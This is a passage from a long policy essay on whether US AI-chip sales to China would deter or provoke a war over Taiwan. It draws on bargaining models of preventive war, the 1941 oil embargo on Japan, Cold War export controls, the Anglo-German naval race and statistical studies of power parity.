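| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.415 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | No |

In the first case, both states would do better by splitting the prize equally forever. The declining state would get 0.50 instead of 0.40, and the rising state would get 0.50 without a war. But they cannot reach this outcome, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep sharing equally once its rival has only a one in ten chance of winning. In the second case, the balance changes too little to justify a war. In the third, the losses from war are so large that even a steep decline is better than fighting.

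With a war cost of 0.1, attacking becomes the better choice once the later chance of winning drops below about 0.43, a fall of only seven percentage points. The threshold is somewhat higher in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) because the declining state makes the offers. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a patient state in Powell's model attacks only when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no decline is large enough to make it attack. Powell also stresses speed, because a rising state can compensate its rival for a small shift in power but not for a large, sudden one.

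### What the model implies for chip sales

A state has a motive for preventive war when it expects to become relatively weaker, not merely because it is already weak. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a weak state has a 0.1 chance of winning it by war both now and later, and fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for it. Attacking then has an expected value of zero, while peace can offer it 0.1. By this reasoning, a China that was far behind in AI and expected to stay equally far behind would have no preventive reason to attack. The parity argument therefore depends on the American lead growing, or on China expecting that lead to turn suddenly into much greater military power.

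A rapid Chinese catch-up could give Washington the same motive. Suppose the United States would win a conflict with probability 0.8 today but only 0.5 after China reached parity. With a war cost of 0.1 and the same weight on the future, attacking now would be worth 0.70, while peace could offer at most 0.46. Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. A government that had chosen to sell China the chips could stop selling them instead of attacking. The danger is greater if China catches up through smuggling, copying or its own inventions, or if a later president regrets the sales.

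Fearon's article offers some support for selling chips to China. A rising state can have good reason to give away part of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. European governments once practised this as "compensation", expecting a state that gained territory to let its rivals make gains too. A large enough shipment of chips could serve the same purpose. But suppose strict controls would reduce China's later chance of winning to 0.1, and looser controls would reduce it only to 0.3. Waiting would then be worth up to 0.28 to China, still less than the 0.40 from attacking. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, a looser policy leaves the United States with seven times China's compute in 2027 instead of twelve times. Nobody knows how to convert those ratios into chances of winning, but if a twelvefold lead frightened China's government, reducing it to sevenfold might not be enough to reassure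 it.

Thompson relies more on dependence, which raises the cost of war. In this model, a moderate increase in that cost has surprisingly little effect. If China's later chance is 0.3 and the cost of war rises from 0.1 to 0.3, attacking is worth 0.20 and waiting 0.10, so attacking is still the better choice. A higher cost makes attacking less attractive, but it also weakens the threat that would win China concessions later. Attacking stops being the better choice only when the cost reaches 0.4. War with a nuclear-armed United States could easily reach that cost, but the loss of a chip supplier probably would not, so dependence might matter only when the military risks left Beijing close to undecided.

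Dependence also creates a commitment problem. Fearon's remedy works only if one state can reliably transfer the sources of power to another. Chips already in a Chinese data centre are a fairly reliable transfer. Access to TSMC is not, because Washington could end it with a new rule, as it did in 2020. Beijing would be giving up its own chip industry in return for a promise that the United States has broken before.

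Selling chips could also strengthen China enough for it to demand more. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more concessions. Powell finds that this kind of problem leads to war only when a concession causes a large jump in power. Gradual sales would be less likely to cause such a jump than a single shipment that let China cross an important threshold in AI.

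The model's most important unknown is how far China's position would fall. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country developing it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage could break any earlier agreement, because no coalition could punish it. If the United States gained it, China's chance of winning a later war would be close to zero. But if enough Chinese nuclear weapons could still reach American cities, China would keep some bargaining power and war would remain ruinous for both sides. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, includes debate over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

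Fearon doesn't treat preventive motives as enough to cause a war. He thinks they made Berlin more willing to take risks in 1914, but that German leaders still seem to have hoped Russia would back down. The theory also fails to explain some wars. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will wait, yet Germany and Japan, which they class as weak and rising, fought in the Second World War. So China could attack Taiwan even if time were on its side.

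### What the silicon shield rests on

The "silicon shield" is the idea that chips protect Taiwan. The journalist Craig Addison made the case for it in 2000, according to an early 2026 analysis in the online publication Domino Theory. Addison argued that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China cut off Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. His version relied on the prospect of foreign help, while Thompson's relies on China's own need for the chips.

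Export controls affect the two versions of the shield argument differently. Controls that keep TSMC's chips out of China remove much of Beijing's own reason for restraint, but they leave America's need for the chips intact and may even increase it. If Addison was right about why the shield works, the controls have not weakened it much. Thompson has to show that Beijing would be deterred by losing the chips themselves, not only by the prospect of fighting the United States.

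The Taiwanese government has begun to play down both versions. President Lai Ching-te told AFP in February 2026 that American support for Taiwan predated the chip industry's importance. Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister, said he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and that Taiwan had mattered before semiconductors because of its geography, values and democracy. Both officials have an interest in saying this while TSMC builds factories in Arizona, because the move worries voters. Polls cited by Domino Theory found that most Taiwanese think the move weakens the shield, and that over 80 percent think TSMC is investing in America because of pressure from Washington.

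Once the United States could make its own advanced chips, destroying TSMC would do little to slow American AI, so China would have less reason to try. But the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, and Beijing might be more willing to test that commitment. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Lyle Goldstein, 2026) warns of the danger to Americans if the factories do lead the United States to defend Taiwan. Moving production to the United States is a benefit to anyone who fears being drawn into such a war, but a threat to Taipei.

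Neither effect will be complete soon. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, but it still has to send most of them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. In July 2026, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, but the Taiwanese government responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). That policy keeps Taiwan important to Washington, but it also keeps the island worth attacking for longer.

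Taiwan is also trying to deter China in a more conventional way. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the island's bet on technology now includes drone swarms as well as chips. Drones could make an invasion fail whether or not Beijing needs TSMC, so their deterrent effect doesn't depend on American export policy.

### What an attack would gain China

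China could not expect to capture TSMC's factories in working order. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, the former chief economist of a think tank under China's main economic planning agency, said that Beijing should seize the company if the West imposed sanctions. But the factories need hundreds of foreign engineers, software updates and constant supplies from Western equipment makers, all of which would stop when a war began. Domino Theory's analysis concludes that seizing TSMC would destroy it. Thompson agrees that the factories would not survive, so China's motive would have to be denying the chips to the United States.

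A successful strike would hurt American AI badly. If America's installed compute would otherwise have doubled every year, two years after losing all new chips the country would have a quarter of the compute it had planned. Taiwanese companies also control more than 90 percent of AI server production, although they are building assembly plants in the United States and Mexico. The damage would extend beyond AI, because TSMC makes many of the older, simpler chips in cars and household appliances. Thompson worries that as China builds its own factories for these chips, it will have less to lose from a shortage and more reason to cause one.

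But the strike would not put China ahead. The United States would still have about three-quarters of the world's installed AI compute, and its researchers could keep using it to improve their algorithms. Huawei makes so few chips compared with Nvidia that it would take many years to close the gap. The United States would also have Intel, which Thompson describes as only a few years behind TSMC, and could buy from Samsung in South Korea. SMIC is further behind than either, and American forces could attack its factories in return.

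A strike would do most to prevent American dominance if it came early, before American companies had installed enough chips to reach it, but that is also when Chinese leaders would be least certain that dominance was coming. By the time they were sure, the chips that mattered might already be in American data centres, where destroying factories in Taiwan would not affect them. Thompson's argument is most persuasive if American dominance takes several more generations of chips to arrive and Beijing can see it coming.

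China would also lose a supplier if TSMC's factories were destroyed, despite the export controls. Smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H200s provide roughly half of the compute available to Chinese firms, and TSMC made nearly all of them. Gaps in American enforcement have therefore preserved some of the dependence that Thompson wants. Strict enforcement would remove much of it, because China would lose less from the factories' destruction if it already had no access to their chips. But a war over Taiwan would probably end rentals and smuggling even if every factory survived, so the prospect of losing these chips deters war in general more than it protects TSMC in particular.

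Missiles alone would also not win Taiwan itself, which Beijing wants most. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that an offensive might both achieve unification and level the contest in AI, but that would take an invasion or a successful blockade. A strike on the factories would give up surprise, destroy much of the island's economy, and probably harden Taiwanese opinion against unification. A covert attack, such as AI-aided hacking to disrupt production, would avoid some of these drawbacks.

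### Evidence about Chinese planning

Most accounts of Beijing's thinking put political aims first. The Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification, which Taiwanese voters increasingly reject. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027. They also point to a party congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and to elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. They expect politics to remain the main consideration and treat AI as an additional incentive.

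They also give reasons for Xi to hold back. China's economy is weak, its forces have little combat experience, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about their readiness. Chinese leaders may also doubt that AGI is close. Much of their policy aims to apply AI in areas such as robotics and manufacturing, and a government that expected a single American breakthrough to decide everything would emphasise other things.

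Nobody has produced direct public evidence that the chip controls changed China's military plans. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that fear of falling behind "could" bring an attack forward, but they cite no Chinese order, deployment or internal document that connects the two. They describe a plausible motive and acknowledge that China's closed political system makes it hard to check.

The timing of Chinese military pressure gives little support to the case. China held its largest exercises around Taiwan in decades in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. That was two months before Washington announced its sweeping controls on AI chips. Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC also came before those controls, though after the restrictions on Huawei. China has held seven major exercises around the island since Pelosi's visit, including practice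 blockades, but arms sales and Taiwanese politics explain these at least as well as chips do. Any practice blockade also rehearses cutting off chips, whatever China's motive, because all of Taiwan's important chip factories are on the island.

In 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted on social media that a Chinese satellite system was watching Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, its research centre and eight factories. The post was officially aimed at Taiwanese separatists, but Domino Theory's analysis interprets it as a warning of what could happen if the export controls continued. If that reading is right, Beijing sees the factories as leverage, but threatening them to win concessions on chips doesn't mean it plans to destroy them.

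China's economic responses can be traced to the controls with more confidence. Beijing restricted exports of rare earth metals and magnets, invested in domestic chipmaking and discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products. Wei Shaojun, a senior figure in China's semiconductor association, warned that looser American rules might be meant to "make us lower our guard" and urged the country to keep building its own chips. These responses cast doubt on Thompson's remedy, which assumes that China will become dependent again if it gets the chance. Chinese companies might well buy American chips if allowed, but their government has kept most of the available H200s out of the mainland.

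Beijing's caution about those chips has two opposite explanations. Chinese leaders may not fear that America will soon gain a decisive lead, since a government that did would want all the compute it could get. Or they may be preparing for a war over Taiwan and want to stop relying on the island's factories, even if that slows China's AI companies for a few years. Whatever they now intend, self-reliance would make such a war less damaging to China.

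Thompson is less certain that China would attack than the starkest version of the argument implies. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, recorded in January 2026, he remarked that "China might not attack Taiwan", which is why chip companies are reluctant to pay for protection against an attack. He expects them to support TSMC's rivals for a commercial reason, the shortage of chips. If Intel and Samsung became good alternatives, the United States would be less exposed to an attack on Taiwan without selling China anything.

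## What do embargoes and arms races outside the nuclear field show?

No public evidence shows that the chip controls changed Beijing's military plans, so the claim that a shortage can drive a country to war depends on earlier cases. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States less than five months after losing most of its oil supply. The Soviet Union was denied advanced technology for more than forty years and never attacked the countries that withheld it. The evidence on the separate question of whether parity prevents war comes from Britain's naval race with Germany before 1914 and from statistical studies of past wars.

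### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its armed forces depended on foreign oil. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90 percent of its oil and that 75 to 80 percent of those imports came from the United States. The United States had been cutting off other goods since 1940, including aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

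President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japan's assets in the United States, which meant Japan needed American permission to spend its dollars. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing, because he expected a complete cutoff to drive Japan to seize the Indies. But hardliners in the State and Treasury departments thought Japan would give way, and they refused every request for permission. When Roosevelt found out, he let the total embargo stand. Britain and the Netherlands took similar measures, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

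Japan had stored enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half and that he doubted it could win a sweeping victory in that time. Morton writes in *Japan's Decision for War* that Nagano at first advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with Washington. By September he was arguing that if war had to come, it should come soon. The head of Japan's planning board warned that month that liquid fuel stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use.

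The naval balance gave Japan a second deadline. In late 1941 its fleet had 70 percent of the whole American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners correctly projected from the two countries' building programmes that the ratio would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. In the Pacific alone, Japan was still ahead in every major class of warship, with ten aircraft carriers to America's three.

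Japan's leaders did not expect to defeat the United States, which had about ten times their industrial capacity. A paper for their conference on 6 September described an American surrender as almost impossible to expect. The leaders hoped that early victories, or Germany's defeat of Britain, would turn American opinion against a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year", but had no confidence beyond that.

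The same conference paper argued that concessions would bring only temporary peace, because a stronger America would return with further demands. This is the commitment problem from a declining state's perspective. The conference set a deadline of early October for diplomacy, but the talks stalled because Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China and the war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused. Tojo became prime minister in October, and his government moved the deadline to the end of November. Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November and attacked on 7 December, to keep the American fleet from interfering while Japan seized South-East Asia and its oil.

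### Did the embargo cause the war?

Japan's leaders chose to expand southwards before they lost the oil. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, they approved the move into southern Indochina and agreed to prepare for war with Britain and the United States. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war, but also thinks the embargo left Tokyo to choose between economic ruin, giving up its empire and fighting. Record cites the political scientist Bruce Russett's judgement that Japan would not have attacked without the embargo. The historian Robert Butow, in Prologue Magazine, rejects the stronger accusation that Roosevelt used the freeze to goad Japan into attacking.

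Much of this disagreement comes from answering different questions. Japan's war of conquest explains why the two countries were heading for a clash, and the embargo helps explain why it came in December 1941. In July, Japan had accepted the risk of war but had not decided to attack, and Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe was still seeking a meeting with Roosevelt in October. After the cutoff, every month of talks used up oil that the navy would need if the talks failed.

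Washington considered something like loosening the embargo. In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if the United States restored trade, supplied oil and stopped interfering in China. Secretary of State Hull thought accepting would be "virtually a surrender". The chief of the American navy and an army planner still favoured a temporary bargain, because it would give them time to reinforce the Philippines. China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, protested bitterly, and the administration dropped the idea.

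Restoring the oil might not have kept the peace. In an exchange with critics published as *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Japan would have used the oil to attack the Soviet Union just when the Soviets needed all their forces against Hitler. He concludes that Roosevelt kept the sanctions knowing that they would draw Japan south. Copeland calls this reading controversial. If it is right, restoring a vital supply can remove the reason for one war while making another possible, which is also the worry about selling chips to a country that wants Taiwan.

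Chips keep working for years, while oil is used up as it is burned. After a cutoff, a Chinese data centre would therefore fall behind gradually as other countries installed newer hardware, rather than stop on a known date. Beijing would have less reason to hurry than Tokyo did, unless its leaders expected the contest in AI to be settled within the next few years.

Japan could also hope to capture the oil it lacked. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) contrasts the oilfields of the Indies with chipmaking, which no country can do alone. Even TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Seizing TSMC's factories would not be enough to keep them running, so China lacks Japan's main motive for conquest, but it still has the motive of denial that Thompson describes.

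### Trade and what states expect of it

Liberal theorists of international relations argue that trade makes war less likely because war would interrupt it. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024) applies this argument to East Asia, citing economic interdependence as one major reason that states there have not fought a war with each other since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. Realists reply that a country that depends on trade is vulnerable and may use force to secure what it needs. In his trade-expectations theory, Copeland tries to explain when each side is right. He argues that a dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue. If it expects a cutoff, it foresees economic and then military decline, and becomes more willing to fight.

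Copeland illustrates dependence with a state whose economy produces 100 units without trade. Trade raises this to 110 because the state can specialise. If its partner cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the economy has come to rely on goods it can no longer get. Copeland measures the state's dependence as the 25 units between 110 and 85, whereas liberals would count only the 10 it gained from trade, and realists only the 15 by which output could fall below the original 100.

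The same numbers can be used to calculate how confident a state must be that trade will continue before specialising makes sense. If p is the probability that trade continues, the expected output from specialising is 110p + 85(1 − p), which exceeds 100 only when p is above 0.6. A government that put the chance of a cutoff above 0.4 would therefore do better to remain self-sufficient, even if its economy grew more slowly. China's reluctance to admit the H200 fits this reasoning, since Washington has changed its chip rules several times in four years. If expectations matter most, a small supply that Beijing trusted could calm it more than a large one that the next administration might stop.

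Copeland's critics raise three main objections. Benjamin Fordham objects to the choice of cases. Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991, nearly all of which included or led up to a crisis or war. Fordham points out that this omits long peaceful relationships, such as the one between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. If countries often expect to lose trade and do nothing, Copeland's method would miss it. Copeland answers that his theory at least partly explains 65 percent of the periods, against 28 percent for a harsher realist theory and 7 percent for the liberal one, and that he included marginal cases that did not support him. That answers a charge of favouritism, but the peaceful cases are still missing. The 65 percent therefore measures how often fear for trade was present when relations broke down, which does not establish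 how often such fear leads to war.

Patrick Shea asks why Japan waited until the oil had stopped if expectations drive states to war. Copeland replies that states try diplomacy first, and that Japan tried three rounds of it in 1941. Shea also notes that an economy can adapt to a cutoff and return to its original level, set at 100. Copeland agrees but says that the country's rivals may have reached 115 or 130 by then. For chips, it matters a great deal whether a country can recover before it falls dangerously behind. Huawei's forecast output, as a share of Nvidia's, suggests that China would need many years to recover.

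Fordham also objects that Japan's politics had already selected, partly through assassination, leaders who would rather fight a war they were likely to lose than give up great-power status. Perhaps a different government would have accepted a humiliating bargain. Copeland replies that Japan's leaders disagreed about war throughout 1941 and that supporters of a deal prevailed through three rounds of talks. But even they would not have given up China on American terms, so the makeup of the government seems to have mattered as well as the oil embargo.

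In August 2022, Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan in *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022). He warned that if Chinese officials suspected Washington would cut off Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island before their economy declined. He advised the Biden administration to reassure Beijing that it could keep buying the chips, even if it could not buy the machines to make them. Two months later, Washington restricted both the machines and the most advanced AI chips.

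China has not attacked in the four years since the cutoff. This counts against any simple version of the theory, but the cutoff was much narrower than the one Copeland feared. It covered the chips that matter most for AI but not those in phones and cars, and China replaced part of the lost supply through smugglers and foreign data centres. Most of China's trade with the West continued, and Copeland expects fear of losing that trade to restrain Beijing.

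Pham and Scholten draw on the same theory to warn, as Graylin does, that broad controls push China towards self-reliance. They would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and publish the conditions for lifting them. They concede that someone who expects a war soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead.

### Forty years of CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to withhold strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. They disbanded it on 31 March 1994. Its lists covered arms, nuclear materials and technology with both civilian and military uses, according to the encyclopedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Until 1957 the allies restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union.

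The CoCom embargo leaked. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom had 17 members and no treaty, and only the United States controlled what buyers did with goods after the first sale. Smugglers supplied the Eastern bloc with mainframes and even supercomputers. Members could also ask for exceptions, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter from a 1979 congressional study, counts the computer sales that CoCom approved. A National Academies panel considered allied cooperation essential to denying the Soviets technology or significantly delaying them.

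*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) traces how shifts in Western computer controls during the 1960s led to shifts in Soviet technology policy. At the end of that decade, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 machines rather than rely on their own designs. Copying saved effort, but it tied Soviet computing to American designs that were already several years old.

Several differences could explain why Japan fought and the Soviet Union did not.

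| | Japan, 1941 | Soviet bloc under CoCom | China and AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier dependence on the supplier | Very high | Low | High for advanced chips |
| Timing of the cutoff | Within weeks | From the start of the Cold War | In steps, with some reversals |
| Result of waiting | Ships run out of fuel | Computers lag behind | AI may lag behind |
| Could conquest replace the supply? | Yes, from the Dutch East Indies | No | Probably not |
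| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Both sides, from 1949 | Both sides |

The Jamestown Foundation (2023) stresses the first of these. Stalin had kept the Soviet Union and its allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe, and neither Moscow nor Beijing sought open trade with the West. CoCom therefore took away little that the Soviet economy relied on. China has built much of its growth on foreign trade, and in that respect resembles Japan more than the Soviet Union.

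Nuclear weapons alone could explain why the CoCom embargo did not lead to war. Attacking the West would have been suicidal for Moscow however much it resented the embargo, as attacking the United States itself would be for China. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so the comparison is less reassuring about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. CoCom still shows that denying a country technology for a long time need not lead to war, even when that country is well armed and hostile.

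Expectations about trade still seem to have affected how tense the Cold War was. Copeland points to the early 1970s, when Soviet trade with America was small but Soviet leaders hoped for much more, and relations improved. Congress then attached political conditions to the trade, Soviet hopes faded, and by Copeland's account a new round of rivalry followed. Raising hopes of trade and then disappointing them may do more harm than consistently refusing to trade. Washington has approved chip sales, restricted them and approved them again, which carries that risk.

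### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 Germany began to build a large battle fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted it to be about two-thirds the size of the Royal Navy, so that Britain could defeat it only by losing enough ships to leave itself vulnerable to other naval rivals. He expected this danger to make Britain more accommodating. Because the plan was to deter a stronger power by narrowing the gap, it is an unusually direct test of the parity argument.

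Britain became more hostile instead. It settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly out of concern about Germany, and brought more warships back to home waters. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than older battleships that Britain's large lead in them lost much of its value. This gave Germany a chance to compete almost afresh, and in 1908 it raised its building rate to four large ships a year. Many people in Britain feared that the Germans were secretly building even faster, and in the panic of 1909 the government ended up ordering eight dreadnoughts in a single year. Germany was in fact building more slowly than the British had feared.

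In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Britain wanted Germany to slow its warship building, and Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany went to war on the continent. Britain was willing to promise only that it would not join an unprovoked attack on Germany, since a broader pledge might have left France to face Germany alone. The talks failed, and Germany went ahead with a law that added three battleships.

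Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany and would build two for every extra ship Germany added. By then the German government needed its money for the army, because Russia was rearming. In 1913 Tirpitz publicly accepted a ratio of 16 to 10. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, or about 1.7 to 1.

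Relations between Britain and Germany were at their worst while Germany was closing the naval gap, and improved after it gave up. The two governments cooperated to contain the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. Relations were therefore calmer under an unequal ratio that both sides accepted than when Germany was approaching equality. But Germany relied on its army for its safety, and having a weaker fleet than Britain's left that army intact. A large American lead in AI would threaten China more seriously than Britain's naval lead threatened Germany if it allowed the United States to overcome all of China's defences, as some writers on superintelligence fear.

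Few historians think the naval race started the First World War, which grew out of a crisis in the Balkans and German fears about Russia's army. The race had more effect on which side Britain joined. In 1912, to counter the German fleet, Britain concentrated its ships in the North Sea while France moved its main fleet to the Mediterranean. In August 1914 British ministers felt obliged to defend the French coast that this arrangement had left exposed. Britain and Germany were trading heavily when the war began. Copeland thinks German leaders expected other powers to shut them out of markets in future, so that the high level of trade was a misleading guide to their incentives.

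### Equal power and the risk of war

The parity argument for chips follows balance-of-power theory, which holds that peace is safest when no state is strong enough to expect an easy victory, so rough equality should deter both sides. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski rejected this in 1958 and proposed power-transition theory, which predicts the opposite. He argued that a dominant state has little need to fight and a much weaker one has little hope of winning, so war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches the leader's strength.

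Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, tested several such claims on every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. A war began in fewer than a hundred of the about 200,000 yearly observations. When Bremer looked at power alone, war was more common between states of roughly equal strength. But when he considered six conditions that make a pair of states prone to war together, neither state being overwhelmingly stronger ranked fifth. Sharing a border came first, followed by having no alliance, lacking an advanced economy and lacking democracy. Having a major power in the pair came last.

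This is weak evidence against parity. The safer pairs were those in which one state was far stronger than the other, and some of them presumably stayed at peace because the weaker state gave way without a fight. China is not going to become that weak. Comparisons of whole countries may also include nothing equivalent to the choice between a twelve-to-one and a seven-to-one American lead in compute.

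Results for the great powers are less consistent. In 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that a more equal distribution of power among them was associated with less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth.

*The War Ledger* (1980), by Organski and Jacek Kugler, distinguishes stable equality between rivals from equality reached as one overtakes the other. It examines 20 periods in relations between leading powers over roughly a century. No war followed in the four periods when one side was clearly stronger, or in the six when the two sides were about equal and neither was overtaking the other. In the other ten, one side was overtaking a rival of about the same strength, and five of those ended in war.

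If overtaking made no difference, all five wars would fall among the ten overtaking cases, and none among the six stable ones, about 6 percent of the time by chance. This figure overstates the evidence for the theory because it treats the wars as independent, when some of the cases belong to the same world war. Still, the pattern suggests that parity could be safe once it had settled, but that the approach to it could be dangerous. Selling chips would speed up that approach. Supporters of parity can reply that China is catching up anyway and that a faster transition would shorten the dangerous period. But in Powell's model, described in the previous section, sudden shifts in power are harder to settle peacefully than gradual ones.

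A declining power often recruits allies, so a challenger may overtake the power itself and still be weaker than its coalition. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips, so China could match American chip designers but remain far behind the group of countries that supplies them.

### Arms races in the statistics

If the United States sells China chips and then spends more to stay ahead, the two countries could end up in an arms race rather than a stable balance. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those preceded by an arms race nearly always ended in war. But he had counted each world war as many separate pairs of countries at war, which inflated the result. When Paul Diehl revised the cases and the measure of an arms race in 1983, most of the effect disappeared.

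| | Disputes after an arms race | Ended in war | Other disputes | Ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Diehl's first group contains only three wars, so one more or one fewer would change the percentage a great deal. Susan Sample later tried to reconcile the two studies and found that, before 1945, disputes between major powers were more likely to escalate when both sides had been building up their forces. Sample found no such effect after 1945, and nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason.

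All of these studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that kept two countries from having one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) instead started from a list of rival states and identified the arms races between them before looking for disputes. It found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. This is a fairer test of deterrence, and the results count against it. But rivals also arm because they expect to fight, which probably explains part of the link between arms races and war.

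These studies measure something quite different from AI. Wallace identified arms races from military spending, but private companies pay for most of the chips in the AI contest. The usual index of national power combines total population, urban population, iron and steel output, energy use, military personnel and military spending. China overtook the United States on that index more than twenty years ago, but that does not show that its AI or its armed forces had overtaken those of the United States.

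The historical record also contains few relevant wars. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, notes that great powers have not fought each other since the Second World War, the longest such peace in 500 years. Most of the evidence on parity between great powers therefore predates nuclear weapons. It also comes mainly from challengers that caught up through their own growth, so it is of little use for predicting what happens when a leader chooses to supply its rival and could stop doing so.

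A better algorithm can also change the balance in AI within months, without any outward sign. Dreadnoughts took two or three years to build, in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could visit or watch, and Britain still misjudged the German programme in 1909. Japanese planners in 1941 could calculate from published building programmes how far their navy would fall behind by 1944. Chinese planners have no comparable figures for AI, so they might see a dangerous decline where there was none, or miss a real one until it was too late to respond.

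## Did nuclear parity make the Cold War safer?

The Cold War is a better test of parity than the dreadnought race, because the same two rivals faced each other for four decades while the ratio between their arsenals changed greatly. The United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949, kept a large lead through the 1960s and lost it in the 1970s. The relationship became less dangerous after 1962. But as the Soviet Union caught up in numbers, it also acquired weapons that could survive an attack, so the superpowers' history alone cannot show which change reduced the danger.

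### How the balance changed

The first table counts every nuclear warhead on each side, including short-range ones. The Soviet figures are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 | 5 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 |
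| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 23,368 | 30,062 | 0.8 |
| 1985 | 21,392 | 39,197 | 0.5 |

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 nuclear weapons in 1967, according to the U.S. government's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

Strategic weapons are the long-range weapons that each superpower aimed at the other's homeland. In the second table, the 1962 figures come from *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, the 1972 figures are the missile numbers in the first agreement to limit strategic weapons, and the 1987 figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *The Arsenals That Will Remain*.

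| | US 1962 | USSR 1962 | US 1972 | USSR 1972 | US 1987 | USSR 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 156 | 44 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,000 | 1,390 |
| Submarine missiles | 144 | 97 | 656 | 740 | 640 | 948 |
| Bombers | 1,300 | 155 | No limit | No limit | 332 | 160 |
| Strategic warheads | Over 6,000 | About 300 | No limit | No limit | 12,252 | 10,896 |

The date of parity depends on which weapons one counts. The Soviet Union passed the United States in land-based missiles around 1970 and in total warheads in the late 1970s, but it still had fewer strategic warheads in 1987. People who say that parity began in about 1970 are usually counting missiles.

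### Monopoly and the case for preventive war

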